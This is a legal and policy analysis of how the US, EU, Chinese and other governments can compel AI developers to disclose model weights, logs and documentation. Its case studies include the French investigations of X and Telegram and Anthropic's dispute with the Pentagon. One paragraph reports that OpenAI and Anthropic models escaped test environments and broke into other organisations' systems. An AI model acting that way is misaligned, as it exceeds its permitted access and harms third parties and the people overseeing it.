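It is less clear whether the government could demand a copy of the weights. By default, the regulations under the Defense Production Act let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", and Anthropic sells access to Claude, not copies of it. The government would reply that the weights already exist, so nobody has to make anything, and that the Act defines "materials" broadly enough to include products and some technical information. It could also point out that the Commerce Department can override the default rule. Both sides have reasonable arguments, but the Act's history helps the developer. The 1950 Act also had a Title II, which allowed the government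 to requisition property and pay for it, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A forced handover of the weights closely resembles requisition, so a judge might doubt that Title I restores a power Congress gave up.

Title VII would also be a weak basis for demanding a copy of the weights. It covers information the government needs to administer the Act, and officials could learn most of what they need from reports or a visit. However, its wording on inspecting property probably allows a controlled inspection.

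Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The powers to compel contracts and gather information are not among the four permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and both were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would extend them to 11 December. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that extends various programmes to the same day, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If that law kept the committee's clause, both powers are in force in early December 2026 but will lapse within days unless Congress extends them again.

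A pending bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would renew the Act until 2031 but narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President could prioritise orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The change might not protect a developer much, since presidents can declare national emergencies fairly freely.

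The government can benefit from a legal power even when it is unclear what the power covers. A company that refuses a valid order under Title I risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. If the order demanded a copy of the model weights and the developer complied, the government would already have them by the time a judge ruled. To prevent this, the developer would need to go to court before the deadline for handing them over.

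### Review before release in the United States

The US government also gets access to models by agreement. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of powerful models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the intended process. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners chosen jointly with the government.

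Testing a model's hacking abilities should normally require only access to a running model, so the government has no obvious reason to take a copy. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) agrees that it imposes no formal obligations but asks whether the government could use the review to impose "soft mandates". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) already calls it a de facto licensing system. In October the administration still had not published the framework, and Conner noted that it was unclear which models it covered and whether taking part would stop a developer from sharing its model with other governments.

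How voluntary the review is depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. Anthropic lost government business over its dispute with the Pentagon, and the June order on foreign nationals temporarily restricted who could use its best models. Other developers will have noticed that the government can harm their business in these ways without the power to compel disclosure.

The White House Accord, which companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might need anything from a written description to a controlled inspection, but hiring one does not by itself give the government a copy of the weights.

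### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's powers are compulsory and explicitly mention weights. They come from the AI Act, which covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is legally based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and other information about whether it complies with the Act, but this covers only a written description of the model. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because that information was insufficient or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model "through APIs or further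 appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out what access the European Commission can request. A request may cover the weights, the computers that host the model, and the model's internal state while it runs, which evaluators may also modify. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission must specify what it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

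The regulation does not say whether "access to model weights" means a copy. Evaluators can do everything it lists on the developer's own machines, so the more natural reading is a controlled inspection combined with deep testing access. But developers must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission could argue that requiring evaluators to work on the company's machines is such a limit. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models. Running a model inside one would require a copy, although the Commission could also use such an environment to connect remotely to the developer's computers.

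A developer could also argue that the regulation goes beyond Article 92, which mentions source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation may not add to the law it implements. The Commission has the better case, since "further appropriate technical means" is broad and source code is only an example of it. The developer's argument would be stronger against a demand for a copy of the weights, because a copy is hard to describe as a means of access.

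Another rule creates a security problem even if the developer doesn't hand over a copy of the weights. The Commission can make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn how they test its model. But the developer uses the same logs to detect theft of the weights. If an attacker took over an evaluator's account during the test, the developer might not find out.

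Neither article lets officials enter a building and take the files, unlike a criminal search such as the one by French police at X's Paris office. The European Commission says it can penalize a refusal by fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, restricting the model's sale or ordering its withdrawal from the EU market. An American developer with no European staff could keep its weights from the Commission by refusing, but might lose its European customers. US export controls might also restrict what it could send to Brussels.

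So far, the Commission has publicly reported using only its powers to request information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The Commission said that more than thirty companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Some requests concerned safety, including outside testing and the monitoring of released models, and others concerned copyright and training data.

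Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. A request by formal decision carries more force. If the same distinction applies to models, the Commission began with the mildest measure available.

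On 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after incidents in which their models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that formal investigations were possible.

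The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some experts think it did not apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. A Commission official said the Act can apply when an escaped model affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission may have no right to access a developer's unreleased models, whose weights are usually the most valuable.

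### Chinese disclosure law

China's laws give its government broad access to weights and restrict other governments' access. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Intelligence officers with the necessary approval may question people, enter restricted places, and examine or collect relevant files. The law doesn't mention AI, but model weights are stored as files, so these powers plausibly cover them. People may report officers who abuse their authority, but the law does not require a court to approve a demand first.

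The duty to cooperate covers only help that relates to intelligence work and follows the law, so it is not the standing order to hand over anything at any time that some foreign commentators describe. Even so, a Chinese developer that received a demand would have little chance of defeating it in court, and the public would probably never hear about it. There is no publicly known case of the law being used to obtain a frontier developer's weights.

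Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public, ordinary regulators can require a developer to explain its training data and algorithms in writing and to provide necessary technical and data support. That support could easily include access for testing, but the rules do not specify whether it could extend to the weights.

The National Intelligence Law applies to citizens as well as organisations. If a Chinese developer moves its headquarters and weights to Singapore, the Singapore company is no longer a Chinese organisation, but founders who are Chinese citizens still have the duty to cooperate. The Chinese government would find it easiest to pressure founders with relatives or property in China.

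Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so the ban covers both weights and logs. In serious cases, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and may lose its business licence.

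The ban applies to data stored in China, wherever the company is legally based. Suppose Heron opened a data centre in Shanghai and a local subsidiary stored a copy of the weights there. If an American court ordered the subsidiary to produce them, the subsidiary would need Beijing's permission to comply. But if Heron Inc. controlled another copy in San Francisco, the ban would not apply to that copy. MiniMax, whose Cayman parent has its head office in Shanghai, would also need permission to give an American court any weights it kept in China.

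American judges do not always excuse a company from producing records when it cites Chinese law. In 2019 an appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks had argued that Chinese law required American investigators to use the treaty process. China's Data Security Law came later and has heavier penalties than many blocking statutes, so a developer could argue that it faced a more serious conflict between American and Chinese law.

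The developers of many Chinese models have already published the weights for anyone to download, so governments have no need to demand them. Governments may still want the logs.

The table sorts these powers by how much disclosure they can compel. Where no court has ruled, the entries reflect the most natural reading of the law.

| Power | Written description | Testing access | Controlled inspection | Copy |
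|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, but hard to justify |
| DPA, Title VII (information) | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Doubtful |
| DPA, Title I (contracts and allocation) | No | Yes, as a customer | No | Disputed |
| US review before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not expected | Not expected |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Not its purpose | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
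| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

### The cloud company as a separate holder

A government that cannot get the weights from the developer might try the company that stores them. Copies of Claude's weights, for example, are on machines Anthropic rents from its cloud providers. No court appears to have decided whether a government can compel a cloud company to produce a customer's model weights, so the analysis below is inferred from rules that courts apply to other files.

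Suppose Heron Inc. keeps its weights in Ireland on servers that it rents from an American cloud company. There is a good argument that the cloud company possesses the files, because they are on its drives, even though Heron owns them. Under the CLOUD Act, the files' location in Ireland would not protect them from an American order.

But the Stored Communications Act restricts what kind of order would work. It protects files that a customer sends to a public computing service and files that the service creates by processing them. The second category fits weights that a developer trains in the cloud fairly well. The Act also requires that the host hold the files solely to provide storage or processing, and hosts meet this condition because cloud contracts normally forbid them to use customers' files for their own purposes. The case for protecting a developer's weights at a cloud company may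 therefore be stronger than the case for protecting users' chats at the developer. A data centre that a landlord built for a single developer might be an exception, because the Act's rules for computing services cover only those offered to the public.

If the Act applies, a private litigant cannot subpoena the weights from the host and must seek them from Heron. Prosecutors would normally need a warrant. They could perhaps show probable cause if they suspected Heron of training on stolen code, but not if officials simply wanted the model. Since 2017, Justice Department guidance has told prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself rather than from its cloud provider, unless doing so would compromise the investigation.

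A valid order would still be of little use if the host could not read the files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies normally have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, from which they could probably work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it uses. They cannot check finer details, such as the training data, without direct access to the customer's code and files. A host without the encryption keys could therefore give a government a useful description of a developer's activities but only an encrypted copy of its weights.

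It is unclear whether a court could order the host to break its own protection. Rozenshtein recalls that the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and that a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not granted that power. The DPA gives the government a firmer basis than the old procedural statute the FBI used, but an order to defeat a customer's encryption would be just as unusual.

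Some hosts also have rights to the models they host. Microsoft, for example, announced in October 2025 that it had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Under the legal-right test, a company with a contractual right to use the weights comes much closer to controlling them than one that only rents out the machines. It would also find it harder to argue that it held the weights solely to provide storage or processing.

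Article 92 of the EU AI Act requires the model's developer or its representative to give access, so the European Commission could not use it against an independent company that hosts the weights. China's National Intelligence Law covers any organisation, which would include a cloud company in Shanghai that stored a foreign developer's weights.

### Trade secrecy, compensation and compelled speech

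A developer would probably first object that its weights are trade secrets. American law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights clearly qualify. But the US Supreme Court noted in 1979 that there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and judges usually set conditions on disclosure rather than forbid it. Federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and the Commission's evaluators also have a duty of confidentiality.

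The developer can answer that such penalties deter officials but not foreign hackers. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency, including its own employees' security files. Government systems are therefore not obviously safe for a frontier model's weights. This is a good reason to have evaluators test the model where the developer keeps the weights, but not to refuse them access.

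The next defence is that the government has taken property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret research data in order to register its pesticides. The agency used the data to assess competitors' products and could also publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that Monsanto's rights depended on what the law had promised when it submitted each set of data:

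- Before October 1972, the law gave no firm promise of confidentiality, so there was no taking.
- From then until the end of September 1978, it promised to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After that, it warned companies how the agency might use or disclose their data. Monsanto submitted its data anyway in exchange for registration, so there was again no taking.

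A developer therefore benefits from getting a written promise of confidentiality before it discloses anything. The DPA's information-gathering power includes one, though the President can override it for national defence. If officials took a copy of the weights under such a promise and then gave it to a competitor, the developer would have a strong claim.

The government's best reply is that the developer's remedy is money. The Court said that Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards, so the agency did not have to stop. Compensation does little for a developer that mainly fears theft or misuse, and the amount might be small. If the government kept the weights secret and only tested them, the developer would keep its customers and its lead over competitors, and a court might find that it had lost little.

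The government might also compare permission to sell an AI model to Monsanto's pesticide registration, and argue that developers accept disclosure in exchange for it. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes that argument harder to win. The Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it took, because permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that it could grant in exchange. A developer would argue that permission to sell a chatbot is not a special benefit either. The government would answer that a model capable of serious hacking is a dangerous product, like a pesticide.

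Finally, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Rozenshtein thinks this could matter if the government forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, since the company might have to express values it rejects, but he regards the question as unsettled. The First Amendment is a weaker defence against an order to hand over existing weights. Courts routinely order companies to produce documents without treating this as forced speech. An appeals court held in 2000 that source code written by a programmer is protected expression, but weights are numbers produced by a training process.

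The defence may work better against a demand for a written description. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could object on the same ground to a report on whether its model is politically biased. It would have more trouble objecting to a report on how many people can open the weights file, because that number is a plain fact.

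A developer's legal home affects which of these defences it has. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are closely affiliated with American ones. If Heron moved its parent company and its weights to Dublin, the Irish parent could not resist an American order by arguing that it compels speech. The parent would keep more of its protection against having property taken without compensation, because the Court held in 1931 that friendly foreigners are entitled to payment for property that the government takes in the United States. It is much less certain that this protection would cover a copy taken from a server in Dublin.

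## What staff, data centres and customers expose a developer to

If Heron moved its parent company to Dublin, its engineers would still be in San Francisco, its servers in Singapore and many of its users in France. Each kind of presence gives the local government a different power. Police can search an office and question the people who work there. They can seize the machines in a data centre, though the company that runs it may also have to obey another government. Where a developer has only customers, the government has nothing to seize, and its main threat is to end the developer's business in the country.

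### The French investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have tried, against the social network X and Grok, the chatbot available on it, most of what a government can do through a local office. Elon Musk controls the American companies behind both.

The case began in January 2025, when a member of parliament and a senior official each complained that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference. In July the Paris prosecutor's office handed the case to the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate suspected tampering with the algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data (Parquet de Paris, 2025). That month prosecutors asked for data on users' posts and access to X's recommendation engine, the software that chooses which posts users see (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says*, 2026). X objected to the two researchers the prosecutors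 wanted to analyse the data and accused both of "open hostility", according to ThePrint. It refused to cooperate. By then the police had authority to search premises, tap phones and summon executives (Dawn, *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, 2025).

Over the next six months, the prosecutors added to their investigation suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images, denial of crimes against humanity, and sexual deepfakes that Grok generated. The dispute was partly about user data. Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) reports that investigators blamed X for withholding basic subscriber details in several hate speech cases.

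On 3 February 2026 officers searched X's French premises, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Paris prosecutor's office announced the search and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to interviews on 20 April, and employees to appear as witnesses that week (Parquet de Paris, 2026). X replied that its French company and staff were "not the focus of this investigation" and that the prosecutors were using them to put pressure on managers in the United States, according to Cyber Daily's *Paris X office raided by French police, Musk summoned for questioning* (2026). X also complained that the prosecutors had bypassed the treaty procedures for obtaining evidence.

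In April the US Justice Department refused to help France through those procedures, according to a letter seen by the Wall Street Journal. *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the letter accused France of trying to regulate a public square contrary to the First Amendment. The Paris prosecutors said they knew of no such letter, according to *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel). If the Journal's account is right, X's legal home protected it, because mutual legal assistance needs the other state's cooperation and the American government could block the procedure that X said France should have used.

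The American government could not stop the investigation, though. Musk and Yaccarino did not attend their voluntary interviews on 20 April. On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutors asked the judges to charge Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI (Parquet de Paris, 2026). If they did not answer a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect as charging them. In late August Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a book due out in September, for Musk to be charged (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*).

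The judges can still drop the case after a charge at this stage. But a French judge's arrest warrant can be turned into a European one, which police throughout the EU would have to act on. A French court can also try people in their absence and fine companies. It could then collect from X's assets in France, including money French advertisers owe the company.

### What a search can find

The prosecutors' announcements do not list what the officers took from X's office. The officers are unlikely to have found a complete copy of the recommendation engine there, let alone Grok's weights, because a company has little reason to keep either in a small foreign office. They could expect to find emails, internal messages, contracts, phones and laptops. These might show who ordered a change to the algorithm and what managers knew about the deepfakes, which is much of what a prosecutor has to prove.

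French law also lets officers who are searching a building use a computer there to collect data from systems elsewhere. If they already know that the data are outside France, they must respect any conditions in international agreements. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which both France and the United States have joined, allows such access to private data if someone with lawful authority to disclose them consents. Without that consent, the officers would normally need to make a treaty request, and the Justice Department had refused to help with those.

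The company can also cut off local access to its files. When tax inspectors searched the Montreal office of Uber, the ride-hailing company, in 2015, managers in San Francisco remotely logged off every computer there. The inspectors could not get the records they wanted, and a Quebec judge later said that Uber's conduct looked like an attempt to obstruct justice. A developer that did this would protect its files but expose its local employees to prosecution.

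An office whose staff cannot open the weights or the logs gives the police little access to either. This lack of access can also protect the staff. In 2022 a court in Versailles acquitted Twitter France (Twitter is now X) and its director of failing to give police information about users. The defence had argued that the French company only promoted the business and that an Irish company held the data. But employees cannot rely on this protection everywhere. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced a suspect's messages. WhatsApp operated separately from Facebook and said it did not have the messages. An appeal judge freed him the next day.

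### The arrest of Telegram's founder

France has had more success with an executive it could reach in person. The messaging service Telegram is run from Dubai, and its founder, Pavel Durov, has French and Russian passports. On 24 August 2024 police arrested him when he landed at Le Bourget airport, near Paris. Four days later judges charged him with offences including complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions and refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful interception. They set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. He denies the allegations. The judges let him travel again for limited periods from March 2025 and lifted the remaining restrictions that November.

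In September 2024 Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. Its policy had previously mentioned only terrorism suspects. France had not searched any of Telegram's servers when the policy changed. The United States got more data too. Telegram reported meeting 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 by the end of the year, so the effect seems to have been substantial, although Durov said that little had really changed.

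Uren doubts that Musk would have been arrested if he had gone to Paris in April, because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the American government behind him. American support seems a much stronger reason than citizenship. French police could arrest Durov because he was in France, and they could have done so even if he had held only a Russian passport. But a government has to consider how an executive's own country might retaliate, and few companies have a protector as powerful as X's. A developer that moved its parent company from San Francisco to a small country might lose some of that protection.

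Executives can avoid countries where they might be arrested, but employees who live there cannot. A government can also stop people from leaving, as China did with the founders of Manus. The risk to staff may give a developer with researchers in London or Bengaluru a stronger reason to obey a local order than any fine would.

### Data centres and the two governments behind them

A data centre may hold model weights and logs that a sales office does not. The government of the country where it stands can send in officers, seize the drives and turn off the power. It can also order the people who run the site to help it. If the operator is foreign, its home government can give it orders as well.

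This is probably common, since Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated 48% of data centre projects abroad by investment value. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries and found projects in 123. They checked its results by hand and searched further when it found nothing clear. They did not count companies that only supplied money or hardware as operators. The projects totalled about $360 billion.

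The 48% may be too low. Projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value, so American companies operated 75% of the value with an identified operator. The true share would be close to 75% if the unidentified operators resembled the others. On the other hand, the question given to Perplexity included the phrase "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects with famous American names. Companies from the host country operated only 11% by value.

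Investment linked to American or Chinese operators involved only American operators in 26 countries, only Chinese operators in eight, and both in five, including Norway. Most host governments therefore share their power over a large site with at most one foreign government, usually the American one.

Suppose a French developer runs its model in an Indian data centre operated by Amazon. India wants a user's logs, and the United States wants the service shut down. Indian officers can seize the machines, but if the drives are encrypted, they will need help from Amazon or the developer to read them. American officers cannot enter the building, but they can order Amazon to close the developer's account, which Amazon's staff could do from Seattle. If India ordered Amazon's local company to keep the service running, Amazon would have to decide which government it could disobey with less harm to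 itself. The French government could also give the developer orders, but being the developer's legal home would not entitle France to overrule India or the United States.

### Where the training takes place

The location of a data centre can also determine which country's law applies to what happens inside it. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, for example, a photograph agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, at the High Court in London. Getty said that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model. Stability was incorporated in England and had its headquarters in London, so the court's power over it was not in doubt. But British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and being a British company did not bring Stability's training elsewhere under that law. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025 because it had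 no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain.

Getty then relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy" of a work into Britain, arguing that the model was such a copy wherever Stability had trained it. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file, but rejected the claim because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because some early versions of the model had produced images with its watermark. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

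If the appeal establishes that weights can be an infringing copy, training abroad will offer developers much less protection, because they could break British law by supplying a model they had trained lawfully elsewhere. Judges disagree about whether models contain copies of the works they were trained on. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them.

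For now, a developer can partly choose which copyright law applies to its training by choosing where to train. Japan, for example, has a broad exception for copying works to analyse data. The preamble to the EU's AI Act is intended to remove this advantage by stating that a developer selling a model in the EU should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Because this depends on where the customers are, moving the data centre makes no difference.

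### Laws that follow the customers

Like the AI Act, several other AI laws apply to developers based elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer by the computing power it used in training, without mentioning where it is based. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

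| Law | Main threshold | Local representative | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Yes, for developers outside the EU, with an exception for many open-source models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An effect on Korean users or the Korean market | Yes, for large companies with no address or office in Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
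| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All four laws mainly require a developer to describe what it does. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. Of the four, only the AI Act provides a way to demand access to weights.

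California does not need developers to appoint a local representative because the developers its legislators had in mind are mostly in the state. If a developer in Toronto ignored SB 53, California's attorney general would have to sue it. Regular sales to Californians would probably establish the minimum contacts the court needs for jurisdiction, but collecting a penalty in Ontario would be harder.

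Local representatives are meant to help with part of this problem. Under the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint one in writing before putting its model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Korea requires a foreign company to appoint a representative if it has more than a million daily users in Korea or its revenue passes certain limits, and holds the company responsible for the representative's breaches.

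A representative gives a government a local contact and, in the EU, a set of documents on its own territory. The representative need not have any model weights, logs or money. Whether the government can punish the representative for the developer's conduct depends on the law. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models target the developer. In 2021 the High Court in London held that a representative appointed under the GDPR was not liable for the foreign company's breaches. But the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its e-Evidence rules do make representatives liable. A law firm or small agency might charge a frontier developer a great deal to accept that risk, or refuse.

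Courts can also base jurisdiction on a developer's customers without any special AI law. In the Ontario case brought by news publishers, including the Toronto Star and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, OpenAI argued that any copying took place outside Canada. In November 2025 the judge ruled that the court could hear the claim anyway, and refused to leave the dispute to the American courts. She did not decide whether Canadian copyright law covers training on foreign servers, so the publishers could still face the difficulty that made Getty drop its main claim.

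The American government disputes how far such authority should extend. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Justice Department later asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to Diena.lt's *JAV siekia prisijungti prie Musko kovos su Briuseliu*. This argument is weak in X's case, because X has its EU headquarters in Ireland and millions of European users. X also took steps to comply while it appealed. A better objection, raised in a challenge to an EU decision on X and summarised on EUR-Lex, is that the decision treats everyone connected to X through shareholdings as one provider, which affects who has to pay. If the court accepts the Commission's approach, a developer could not limit its exposure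 by selling in Europe through a subsidiary with little money.

### A developer with no local assets

Suppose Heron has two million daily users in South Korea but no office, staff or servers there, and it refuses to name a representative. The Korean government can fine it up to 30 million won, but Heron can ignore the fine because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. The government would then have to go through companies that Heron needs, and could try to make Apple and Google remove the app from their Korean stores, card companies stop processing subscriptions, or telecoms companies block the website. Each step would need its own basis in Korean law.

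Such pressure works only on a company that wants access to the market. The American company Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet and sold access to police forces. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total for using Europeans' photographs. Clearview had no office in the EU, said it had no customers there, and did not pay. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which would at least make it risky for them to visit.

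Closing its office in Brazil in August 2024 protected X's staff, but not its revenue or the bank accounts of its sister company Starlink. A Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had threatened to arrest X's legal representative for disobeying orders to block users' accounts. After the office closed, Moraes ordered X to name a new representative. When it did not, he had internet providers block the site and threatened to fine people who used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get round the block. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet company, and took money from them towards X's fines. X then appointed a representative, blocked the users' accounts and paid the rest of the fines. It was back online on 8 October, less than six weeks after the block began.

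Investors take this risk seriously enough that companies disclose it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, warned in 2026 that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into Grok's sexual images, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

Blocking also has legal and technical limits. Before protests on 24 October 2026, the French prime minister asked four telecoms companies to prepare to block TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, and later apparently X, according to KultureGeek's *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat et X*. The plan relied mainly on DNS filtering, which stops a phone from looking up a site's address. Users can avoid it with a VPN. The companies reportedly wanted a signed decision with reasons before acting. France's highest administrative court had annulled an earlier block of TikTok in New Caledonia,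 and it allows such blocks only if they are indispensable, temporary and the least restrictive measure available. The government did not use the plan.

In January 2025, Italy tried to restrict DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no assets in the EU. Italy's data protection authority questioned the company about its chatbot, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so anyone in Italy with powerful enough computers could still run it.

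## Whether a frontier developer could leave its home country

When X closed its Brazilian office, it gave up one market and kept its engineers, computers and investors. A developer that wanted to escape its home government would have to take all of these with it. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US government led people in America and Europe to ask whether the company could leave the US.

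### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and refused the new terms on 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract (AI News, 2026). Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing it.

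Hegseth relied on two statutes, and courts have reached different results on them. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the broader designation in August. The statute used for that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. In September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that statute covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction prevents it from enforcing the broader ban.

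Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has previously reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

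British officials saw an opportunity in the dispute. The prime minister's office supported the technology department's proposals for a larger London office and a second listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Officials planned to present the proposals to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May. Even if Anthropic had accepted both, its parent company would still have been incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco.

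### The argument that a developer cannot leave

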